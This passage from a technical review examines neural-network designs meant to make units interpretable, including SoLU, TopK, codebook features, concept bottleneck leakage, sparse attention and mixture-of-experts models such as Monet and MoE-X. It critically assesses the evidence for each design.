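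The exponential still makes neurons compete within a single input, as the last two rows show. Neurons 1 and 4 carry the weak pattern, and neuron 3 doesn't. When the weak pattern is alone, as in the second row, neurons 1 and 4 differ from neuron 3 by 2 after normalization. When neuron 2 is also strongly active, the difference falls to 0.03. Without SoLU, normalizing (1, 4, 0, 1) directly would leave a difference of 0.67.

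Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are active. The others are spread across neurons. They have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active and the normalization scales them up.

To look for the second tier, the researchers compared passages at many levels of activation, before and after normalization. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Far more of the passages with weak activations were unrelated to either word after normalization than before. The sorting was not blind and covered only one neuron, so the result is suggestive at best. It also shows only that unrelated signals reach later layers, not how much the output depends on them.

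The performance figures are indirect evidence that the output depends on the hidden features. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, and they recovered once normalization let spread-out features through. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. However, they had added the normalization to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They now attribute at least part of the recovery to hidden features, which leaves open how much came from easier training.

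"Softmax Linear Units" describes SoLU as a double-edged sword. SoLU made some features much easier to study, but the paper suggests that many others remained essential to performance and became harder to study than in an ordinary model. Anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss those features and wrongly believe they had understood the layer. The paper still calls SoLU an improvement, because many more features could be understood than before. That is fair if the aim is to collect understandable features, but it doesn't show that the readable neurons are all the units the network computes with.

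Some evidence also suggests that SoLU models differ internally from conventional GeLU models even when they perform equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an experiment that joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between them. At every layer tested, the loss rose more when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round. This may be because a linear map cannot recover everything the GeLU layers need from the SoLU layers' output. If so, a neuron with a clear meaning in a SoLU model may have no simple counterpart in a conventional model.

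### What an exact limit fixes

A TopK operation blocks weak signals by setting them to exactly zero. With K = 1, the inputs (0, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 4, 0, 1) both become (0, 4, 0, 0), and no later normalization can recover the difference. Korznikov and colleagues contrast their TopK transformer, which sets an exact limit on active neurons, with SoLU. They argue that SoLU's soft sparsity can mask polysemantic neurons without removing them. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model can work well with exact limits in all but its last two layers, if it is moderately larger than an ordinary model.

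But an exact limit doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic that went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and a different token follows each. The usual training loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses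 between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic, and they turned to SAEs. An SAE is trained to minimize the squared error of its reconstruction, which does not necessarily create the same incentive to merge features. But Bricken and colleagues' example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero, and merging two features would only raise it. Korznikov and colleagues combine their exact limit with a very wide layer in a small model trained on children's stories, which may partly explain why their neurons were easier to describe.

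### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Research on image classifiers had already found a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first score an image for concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as "black wings", and then predict the answer from those scores. Unlike in SoLU, people decide in advance what each unit should mean, but the scores often carry other information too, which is known as leakage.

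Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

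The scores were probabilities, which reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. An image that is clearly not a 4 gets a different score from one that is only probably not a 4, and these differences contain information about the image's general shape. As with SoLU, a person would read the scores as "not active" while the next part of the network used the variation among them. The first network had no training on odd and even digits, so leakage doesn't require training that rewards it.

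Rounding each score to yes or no removes these gradations, much as TopK removes weak activations. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage as information in the learned concepts beyond what the true labels contain. By their definition, a model has no leakage if it uses yes-or-no concepts and its two halves learn separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that 100 yes-or-no labels based on random divisions of the images still predicted whether the number shown was odd or even with 78 percent accuracy. Unrounded scores for the same divisions reached 92 percent. So yes-or-no units can together carry useful information even when none of them means anything to a person.

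Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends some leakage in the paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that the chosen concepts are usually too few to determine the answer, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. He trained a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. During training, he penalised errors it made after he replaced its concept scores with the true labels. The classifier reached 73 percent accuracy, against 48 percent for a model restricted to the 22 concepts.

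The labelled concepts also kept their role. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most important activations for each bird, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the restricted model. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then only partly explain each prediction, but thinks a partial explanation of an accurate model is worth having.

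His defence requires the extra information to be separable from the part of the representation that stands for the concept. In his bird classifier, the extra information has its own 500 activations, so a user can correct a concept without changing that information. But in SoLU, the hidden features pass through the same neurons that readers have labelled, so changing the activation of a neuron labelled "left or right" could also change an unrelated feature.

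## Codebook features, where activations are quantized

A neuron can carry information unnoticed because its activation can vary continuously. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) removes this variation by restricting a layer's output to a sum of vectors from a learned list, with each vector either included or left out.

This technique, vector quantization, comes from data compression. It differs from the quantization that makes models more efficient to run, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman found in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) that such rounding can change the explanations standard tools produce for an image classifier while its accuracy stays about the same.

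### From an activation to a few codes

Tamkin and colleagues took trained transformers, inserted codebooks and continued training. A codebook is a list of vectors, usually 10,000 of them, and each vector is a code. It can sit after an attention head or after an MLP, in both cases before the output joins the residual stream. Each head has its own codebook. For every token, the codebook processes the activation a in three steps:

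1. It computes the cosine similarity between a and each code c, which is (a · c) / (|a||c|). This depends on the directions of the two vectors and not on their lengths.
2. It keeps the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. It replaces a with the plain sum of those k codes.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and four codes, east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1), and that k is 2. The activation (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32, −0.95 and −0.32 to these codes, so the layer passes on east plus north, which is (1, 1). The activations (30, 10) and (1, 3) also become (1, 1), so the differences between the three are lost to the rest of the network.

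Gradient descent has trouble with this step. Moving (3, 1) to (3, 1.1) doesn't change the output, so there is no gradient to show which direction to adjust. Tamkin and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes the backward pass as if the activation had not been replaced. Only the chosen codes receive a gradient.

The training loss combines the ordinary loss for predicting the next token with the mean squared distance between the activation and the sum of codes that replaces it. Without the distance term, codes often grew longer and made training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores their length. The gradient of this term updates only the codes, pulling them towards the activations. The researchers found this restriction important for preserving the network's abilities.

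Their argument for codes is that a code is either on or off, while a direction can represent different features at different strengths. For example, a later layer that computes softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7) can distinguish three ranges of x, because the first entry is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. Someone who labelled the direction from its strongest activations would see only the third range.

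The network is still partly continuous. Attention heads and MLPs read the full residual stream, and each head computes its attention weights before a codebook quantizes its output. In the language models that Tamkin and colleagues analysed most closely, only the attention heads have codebooks, so the MLPs add unrestricted vectors. In these models, the argument that built-in features are faithful by construction therefore applies to what a token receives from other tokens, but not to the processing within a token.

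### A task with known states

Codes are easier to judge when the right features are known in advance. Tamkin and colleagues built an artificial task from a finite-state machine, a system that moves from one state to another by fixed rules. Theirs has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each has ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. They wrote out walks through the machine digit by digit, so that 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and trained four-layer transformers to continue them. A good model should generate only transitions the machine allows.

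| Codebooks on | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Allowed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

The researchers analysed the model in the third row, which has one active code per codebook. It is the most readable network in this experiment but does the task worst, and more than a third of its transitions break the machine's rules. The only model with codebooks everywhere that performs almost as well as the original has 128 active codes in layers of 128 neurons, which is hard to call sparse.

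Its codes are very precise, though. In the last three MLPs, some codes respond to the second digit of one particular state, and others respond to a particular digit following a particular state. The machine has 100 features of the first kind and 686 of the second, together far more than the 128 neurons. The researchers compared each state code, as a detector of its state, with the best neuron, set to catch the same share of the state's appearances. When a code was active, its state was present 97.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the neurons.

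Comparing a code with a single neuron is a weak test, since a direction across many neurons of the ordinary network might detect states just as well. A match between a code and a state also doesn't show that the network uses the code.

To address that second worry, the researchers next replaced the active code with one belonging to a different state and compared the resulting prediction with the correct one for the new state. Over 500 random pairs of states, swapping the codes in the MLPs moved the prediction almost all the way to the new state's correct prediction. This is an interchange intervention with the mapping between codes and states fixed in advance.

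This experiment is limited evidence about individual codes. Swapping the code in just one MLP had a much smaller effect, so a group of codes across layers represents the state. Also, with k = 1, the code is everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, and replacing whole MLP outputs across several layers would probably shift an ordinary network's predictions too. With a codebook, though, one fixed vector per layer can represent a state wherever it occurs.

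Some codes respond to several states, and this becomes more common in later layers. The last MLP uses only 247 codes, too few for each of the 786 features to have its own. Tamkin and colleagues found that states sharing a code tend to have similar next-token predictions. Suppose 59 is the only successor of state 40 that begins with 5. Then 9 must follow the digits 4, 0, 5, as it must follow many other sequences. A late code shared by those sequences has a role closer to "predict 9" than to "recognise state 40", although its activating examples would look like an arbitrary mixture of states. The code may still be a good unit, with a role that is visible only in its effect on the network's predictions.

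### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million on Wikipedia articles. Their main versions use eight active codes per attention head. The smaller model's next-token accuracy was 57.9 percent with codebooks and 59.3 percent when fine-tuned without them. The larger model's was 46.7 percent with codebooks and 50.5 percent without. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters matched the larger codebook model, so by that measure the constraint was equivalent to removing more than half the model's parameters. Codebooks on the MLPs, with 100 active codes, lowered accuracy by eight points in the large model and not at all in the small one.

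Some codes in the larger model respond to months after a preposition, names beginning with B, or years in the 2000s. The researchers wrote text-search patterns for codes like these and used them to measure precision. On average, the codes were over 30 percent more precise than the best matching neurons. The researchers had picked codes that already looked readable and written the patterns to suit them, which they acknowledge may favour the codes slightly. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) points out that the evidence for the method's interpretability is mainly qualitative.

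The researchers could interpret most codes in the one-layer model, but many in the larger model made no sense to them. In a summary for Stanford AI Lab, they leave open whether understanding those codes requires more effort or better model training.

To test whether readable codes affect the output, the researchers steered the models by switching codes on at every token as the model wrote. They chose codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage and whose passages shared a topic. In a mild version, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in its head. In a strong version, eight copies of it replaced all eight. They then used a simple word search to check whether the text mentioned the topic.

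Without steering, 7.5 percent of the Wikipedia model's texts mentioned football. Mild steering raised this to 47.5 percent and strong steering to 95 percent. For films, the figures were 27.5, 42.5 and 90 percent. The children's story model mentioned dragons in 2.5 percent of its stories without steering and 65 percent with mild steering. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds steering of pronoun gender.

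These effects are large, and they show that the codes do more than accompany a topic. They are weaker evidence that a code is the unit the network uses for the topic. The mild football result took 18 codes at once. The strong version uses eight copies of one code, a state the network can never reach by itself because the codebook always selects eight different codes. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding a vector to their activations, so steering can work without identifying the network's own units. Testing whether the model normally uses these codes to write about dragons would require switching them off in stories that already contain dragons.

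Steering can also make one code in a combination look solely responsible for an effect. Suppose later layers produce dragons only when codes P and Q are both active, and Q is active in nine out of ten stories. Forcing P on would produce dragons in about nine out of ten stories, so P would look like the dragon code. But it would have no effect in the tenth story, and it might mean something else when combined with a third code. Detecting this would require repeating the steering in many contexts where different codes are active alongside P.

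### How much eight codes can carry

Choosing one code from 10,000 conveys log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13.3. The number of ways to choose eight is

(10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,993) / (8 × 7 × … × 1) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷

and the base-2 logarithm of this is about 91 bits. Eight separate choices would convey 106 bits, but the order of the codes makes no difference to their sum, which removes about 15.

Tamkin and colleagues compare the 91 bits with a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, which holds 16,384 bits. In a summary for the research group FAR AI, they write that the bottleneck shrinks an activation's information content by a factor of more than 100. That comparison overstates the reduction for the attention codebooks, because each one quantizes the output of a single head. The larger model has 16 heads per layer, so a head's output has 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, and the reduction is about elevenfold.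 Across 24 layers, each token also passes through 384 codebooks and activates 3,072 codes, so explaining one prediction from the labels of its codes would mean reading a long list of labels.

The gap between 13 and 91 bits means that combinations of codes could have meanings of their own, a possibility Tamkin and colleagues discuss, but it does not prove that they do. The gap would exist even if every code had one fixed meaning, and eight labels would then describe the whole set.

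Tamkin and colleagues reply that ranking codes by cosine similarity is too simple a rule to select complicated combinations. This is partly right. In the example with four compass points, no activation can select east and west together, because whatever is close to one is far from the other. Only four of the six possible pairs can occur, so 91 bits is an upper limit. But north can still appear with either east or west, which is enough for north to have two meanings. One would expect unreadable codes in the larger model if meaning often lay in combinations, but also if the codebook had too few entries. They suggest both trying larger codebooks and searching for codes that regularly appear together.

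Even a single code can carry more information than it needs to identify a state. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a standard definition by which a representation of a variable is minimal if it contains only information about that variable. Identifying one of 100 states takes 6.6 bits, but a code in the finite-state network can carry 13.3, so the network could have given each state a hundred codes and used the choice among them to record something else. It mostly didn't, since the second and third MLPs used 1,027 and 943 codes for the 786 features, which leaves little room for extra information. This count is better evidence for the codes than the 13.3-bit limit is.

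A related experiment suggests that restricting features to on or off may push information into frequently active features that are hard to interpret. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. These methods are post-hoc, but their output is a sum of unweighted vectors, as in a codebook. The average feature became easier to describe, but when the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the advantage disappeared and ordinary features scored slightly better. One binary transcoder had a feature that was active on more than half of all tokens with no recognisable pattern, while no feature of the matching ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10 percent.

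Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. They also sorted features by interpretability score into groups with roughly equal total activity, and ablated one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect. If codebooks behave the same way, a study that describes only the interpretable codes will miss much of what the network depends on.

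### A new network or the old one

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning with codebooks means "interpreting a new network rather than the original one". Their control experiments give some idea of how much the new network differs from the original. They compared the usual procedure with training only the codebooks while the rest of the model was frozen, and with training from random weights. All the models compared have codebooks on their attention heads. The scores are next-token accuracy for the two text models and allowed transitions for the state machine.

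| Model | Fine-tuned as usual | Rest of model frozen | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 57.9% | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| State machine, 4 layers | 96.4% | 58.5% | 52.4% |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 46.2% | 31.2% | 38.5% |

Performance drops sharply when the original weights stay frozen, so the original models were not already passing information in a form that a few on-or-off codes could capture. Fine-tuning changed how they represent information, but it did not necessarily remove the old features. The original Wikipedia model may well have had a direction for months, with graded strengths that a code cannot express.

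Starting from the trained model improved the codebook model's score on Wikipedia by almost eight points, which suggests that the codebook model inherited something. But the original model had learned from a much larger collection of text, so what carried over could be general knowledge of language rather than particular features. On the children's stories, a random start did nearly as well, so most of that model's performance could have come from features it learned under the constraint. These scores can't show whether a given code has a counterpart in the original network.

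Some later researchers avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a separate encoder, codebook and decoder on the activations of a frozen language model and assigns each token's activation to one code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also learns a codebook after the language model has been trained. In one model, its method assigned the word "entertainment" to one vector in a negative film review and to another in a positive one, and each vector was strongly associated with its review's verdict. Such codes describe the original model, but they have the same weakness as an SAE because the model doesn't use them in its computation.

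### Other discrete bottlenecks

Quantizing a network's activations does not by itself make them interpretable. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) examined the codes an agent had learned for representing images of its surroundings. A few of the 477 codes consistently corresponded to stone, grass or water, but nearly all the rest were far less consistent.

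The usual tests can also understate a layer's importance when its activations are quantized. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes image models in which changing an activation before the codebook had almost no measured effect, because the quantizer kept returning the same code. In the compass example, moving (3, 1) to (2, 1) does nothing, even though the layer's output could matter a great deal. The paper's proposed alternative is to swap one code for another, much as Tamkin and colleagues did with their state codes.

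In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made a network's wiring discrete. The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers, and each new result is appended to the list instead of being added to the existing numbers. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP reads two numbers and returns one. The choices of what to read start as soft mixtures and harden into single selections during training, but the numbers remain continuous.

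This lets the researchers translate the trained network into a program. They match each head to a simple rule, such as "copy the previous value", fit a formula to each MLP and join the pieces in Python. The resulting programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, though on one of the others accuracy was only 2 percent. The last step, algebraic simplification, can hide how the network works. For the task of detecting whether two bits differ, the simplified formula is x + y − 2xy. In the network, an MLP multiplies shifted versions of x and y, and the output layer adds further multiples of both to correct for the shifts. The formula describes the function exactly but omits the intermediate quantities needed to predict the effect of an ablation.

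Changing the constraint also changed the algorithm. On a task that asks for the larger of two successive values, a Discrete Transformer with MLPs computed x_(t−1) + ReLU(x_t − x_(t−1)). When the researchers removed the MLPs, training produced a head that finds the larger value and copies it. On another task, the network normally used the rule

y_t = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t

The researchers then blocked its access to the two most recent values of y, and it learned a different rule:

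y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)

Using the first rule to replace y_(t−1) gives the second, so the two networks should give the same answers, though they use different earlier values. Before training began, the researchers had chosen which earlier values each network would use.

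## Sparse attention and mixtures of experts, where only the routes are constrained

In the Discrete Transformer, restricting which earlier values a network could read changed the algorithm it learned. Sparse attention and mixtures of experts restrict only the routes that information takes. Sparse attention limits which positions in a text a token can draw information from, and a mixture of experts limits which blocks of weights process the token. Both make a new selection for each input, whereas weight sparsity removes connections permanently. The activations at a selected position or block can take any value.

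Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call mixtures of experts the dominant way to scale language models. So if routing alone made a network's units readable, many existing models would already have readable units.

### Positions and words

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and each key is that position's score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position.

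Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 become weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax, a common replacement, converts the scores to the closest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to 1. Here that list is 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the third position contributes nothing to the sum.

The vector at a position usually contains information from other positions too, so these weights don't reliably show which words the network used. In a review that reads "the film was not good", a head could put all its weight on "good" and still receive information about "not".

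Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested how much this matters. They trained small classifiers on three tasks, two about the sentiment of a text (IMDb and SST) and one about its topic (20News). Some used a transformer and others a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text in both directions. The researchers estimated each word's importance from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's embedding, and from the change in the output when they removed the word. They did the same for the internal vector at each position. Then they compared these rankings with the attention weights, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. These are the gradient results for IMDb:

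| Model | Attention and words | Attention and internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Sparse attention identified important internal vectors more accurately but important words less accurately. The improvement is partly arithmetic, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. The decline is less consistent, since on SST sparsemax raised the BiLSTM's correlation between attention and word importance from 0.25 to 0.45. The results also depend on how importance is measured. Removing internal vectors from the IMDb transformer gave correlations of only 0.10 with softmax and 0.19 with sparsemax.

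Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so the vectors generally mixed several words. Sparsemax gave slightly lower averages in five of six comparisons, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that sparse attention may encourage even more mixing. Their data support the weaker conclusion that sparse attention leaves the mixing largely in place.

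Another of their experiments shows how easily information can move. They pushed a BiLSTM's attention weights on IMDb as far as possible from their original values while keeping the rest of the model frozen, and accuracy fell from 90 to 76 percent. When they trained a new model to have such different weights, accuracy was 90 percent again. The new model had presumably learned to put the information at the positions that received high attention weights.

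### Removing connections from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention much sparser in larger models that others had already trained. They gave each head a gate for every pair of positions. The gate opens with probability sigmoid(q · k), where q is the query and k the key, and a closed gate sets that attention weight to zero. They then fine-tuned the model to

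minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to L ≤ τ

where L is the loss for predicting the next token and τ is a target close to the original model's loss. In practice, training minimises the number of open gates plus λ(L − τ), and λ changes as training proceeds. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and prediction counts for more. When the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. Nobody has to decide in advance how many connections each head may keep.

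The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2 (124 million parameters, original loss 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (7 billion parameters, original loss 2.25). Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with 0.22 percent of attention connections left in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo. A GPT-2 head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 possible connections if each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens. At 0.22 percent, about five would remain.

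Some of the lost connections probably carried no useful information. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to some token even when none is useful. In GPT-2's later layers, much of the attention goes to the first token. In the gated model, a head can close all its gates, and attention to the first token almost disappears from those layers.

To see whether the sparse models were easier to explain, Draye and colleagues looked for circuits in tasks such as copying a letter sequence or choosing a year later than one already mentioned. They patched each part with its activation from a contrasting prompt and ranked the parts by how much this changed the answer. Then they froze all but the highest-ranked parts and counted how many they needed to keep to recover 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. Copying took 9 attention heads in the sparse GPT-2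 and 61 in the original. Across tasks and models, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections.

Some of the fall in connections was expected, because the sparse models have over 200 times fewer to choose from. The test also measures sufficiency, so it could miss contributions that offset each other, as in the four-part network. For each model, the researchers tried freezing parts at zero and at their mean, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The smaller circuits are evidence of simpler routing, but they have not passed a strict test of faithfulness.

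Sparse attention doesn't show what the routes carry, so Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both the sparse-attention and original versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how features related to "large" influence the prediction "small". Five heads accounted for 80 percent of this influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Sparse attention made the tracing much easier, but the features still came from transcoders, which were trained post hoc and have their own reconstruction error.

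The gates also leave a small bypass, because the softmax runs over all positions before any gate closes. A closed position can therefore still change the weight of an open one. Suppose one position has q · k = 8, so its gate is almost certainly open, and 60 others have q · k = −8, so theirs are almost certainly closed. GPT-2 divides these products by 8 before the softmax, which gives the open position a weight of 0.11. If the other products fall to −24, their gates remain closed but the open position's weight rises to 0.48. The tracing method holds attention weights fixed, so it would miss this effect.

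The sparse models also provide only limited evidence about the originals. In GPT-2, the most important heads for a task overlapped by 40 to 50 percent between the sparse and original models. Among individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. But it means that a circuit found in the sparse model is not a reliable guide to the original model's circuit.

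### Monet and the removal of experts

A mixture of experts replaces one large MLP with several smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest, and converts their scores into weights. The layer's output is

y = ω₁f₁(x) + ω₂f₂(x) + … + ωₘfₘ(x)

where fⱼ is expert j, and the weight ωⱼ is zero for every expert the router did not select.

A router that selects 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible pairs to choose from, so its choice conveys at most 4.8 bits. With so few routes, each expert has to handle many unrelated subjects. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) therefore built models of up to 4.1 billion parameters with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each one from two halves, with 512 choices for each half.

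In the simpler of Monet's two versions, this works like multiplying out brackets:

(a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd

Here a and b are the outputs of two first halves, and c and d are two second halves. The four products on the right are the experts, but the network calculates the left side, where no expert appears separately. Deleting an expert means removing one product from the right side, which is well defined but doesn't make each product a natural unit of the computation. Each half also belongs to 512 experts.

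To find specialised experts, Park and colleagues recorded how often the router selected each one on questions from 14 academic subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice that for any other subject. On average, each subject was assigned 2.2 percent of the experts, or nearly 5,800 per layer. No expert in OLMoE, a conventional mixture of experts, met the rule.

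They then deleted each subject's experts and tested Monet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Averaged over the 14 subjects, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on the targeted subject and 0.2 points on the others. The damage was selective but small. Monet models of about this size score around 35 percent on the exam, and guessing would give 25, so the deletions removed between a quarter and a third of the margin over guessing on the targeted subject. Much of the model's knowledge of a subject must have been outside the deleted experts.

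Deleting specialised neurons from an ordinary Llama-style model hurt performance on other subjects more than deleting experts from Monet did. But the comparison favours Monet, because the same kind of rule selected 6 percent of the Llama-style model's neurons per subject, nearly three times the share of experts deleted from Monet.

The results for programming languages are stronger. In a version of Monet trained on code, the researchers deleted the experts for one language at a time and measured the share of problems that the model could solve in at least one of 100 attempts:

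| Experts deleted | Change in that language | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

The changes are in percentage points. Removing the Java experts had the largest side effect, a loss of 5.3 points in Python. This is good causal evidence that the model needs each group of experts for the matching language and mostly doesn't need it for the others.

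This evidence is about groups of experts, though. A set of thousands of experts can specialise in Python even if its members have no stable roles. For individual experts, Park and colleagues offer mainly examples of the tokens that activate them. In one layer, different experts respond to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian", so the router uses context as well as spelling. But the expert labelled "chemical compounds" also responds to "Formula F1" and to the hormones T3 and T4, so it may instead detect letters that come before numbers. The examples are not enough to tell, and Park and colleagues leave a quantitative test of such labels to future work.

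### MoE-X and the neurons inside experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) treat the neurons inside the experts as the features. They point out that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which whole blocks of neurons are set to zero. Their chess models have 8 experts with 2,048 neurons each, and the router selects 2 experts per token, so at most 4,096 of the 16,384 neurons can be active for any token.

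Routing by itself does nothing to make the selected blocks sparse. With the smooth activation function GeLU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 available neurons were nonzero. Replacing GeLU with ReLU reduced this to about 313. Yang and colleagues reduced it further, to 166, with a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons. It avoids running every expert by assuming that the values entering an expert's ReLU follow a normal distribution. If they have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected number of active neurons is

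D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They call the resulting model MoE-X.

Chess provides 768 known features to compare the neurons with, each a fact such as "a white knight is on f3". Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons with at least 95 percent precision recover the whole board.

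| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Monet, better-scoring version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary mixture with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

The ordinary mixture scores higher than either dense model, which is some evidence that routing helps. But the mixture has four times as many neurons as the dense model, and coverage always uses the best one, so the extra neurons could raise the score without making a typical neuron any clearer. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, and the new router added only about 0.01.

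The starting point also mattered. The main MoE-X model began from a trained dense model's weights. When trained from scratch, MoE-X had a slightly lower reconstruction score than the dense model that trained for longer. Yang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to MoE-X because each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens. They may be right, but the effect of routing is still hard to separate from the effect of training.

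Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they share halves. The lower scores are compatible with the deletion results, since a network could have no neuron for a knight on f3 and still keep most of its ability to write Python in one large group of experts.

Yang and colleagues describe MoE-X as more faithful than an SAE because reading its neurons doesn't reduce performance, while running GPT-2 through an SAE does. This is correct, but reading the neurons of any dense model doesn't reduce performance either. Yang and colleagues did not remove or change neurons to test whether MoE-X uses the board facts they detect to choose its chess moves.

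### Superposition inside experts

Newer evidence favours neurons in experts over neurons in dense models. Herbst and colleagues trained probes that could read only k neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe with k = 1 should do badly and improve as k grows. In experts, one neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score, while single-neuron probes did worse in dense models. The gap widened as routing became sparser.

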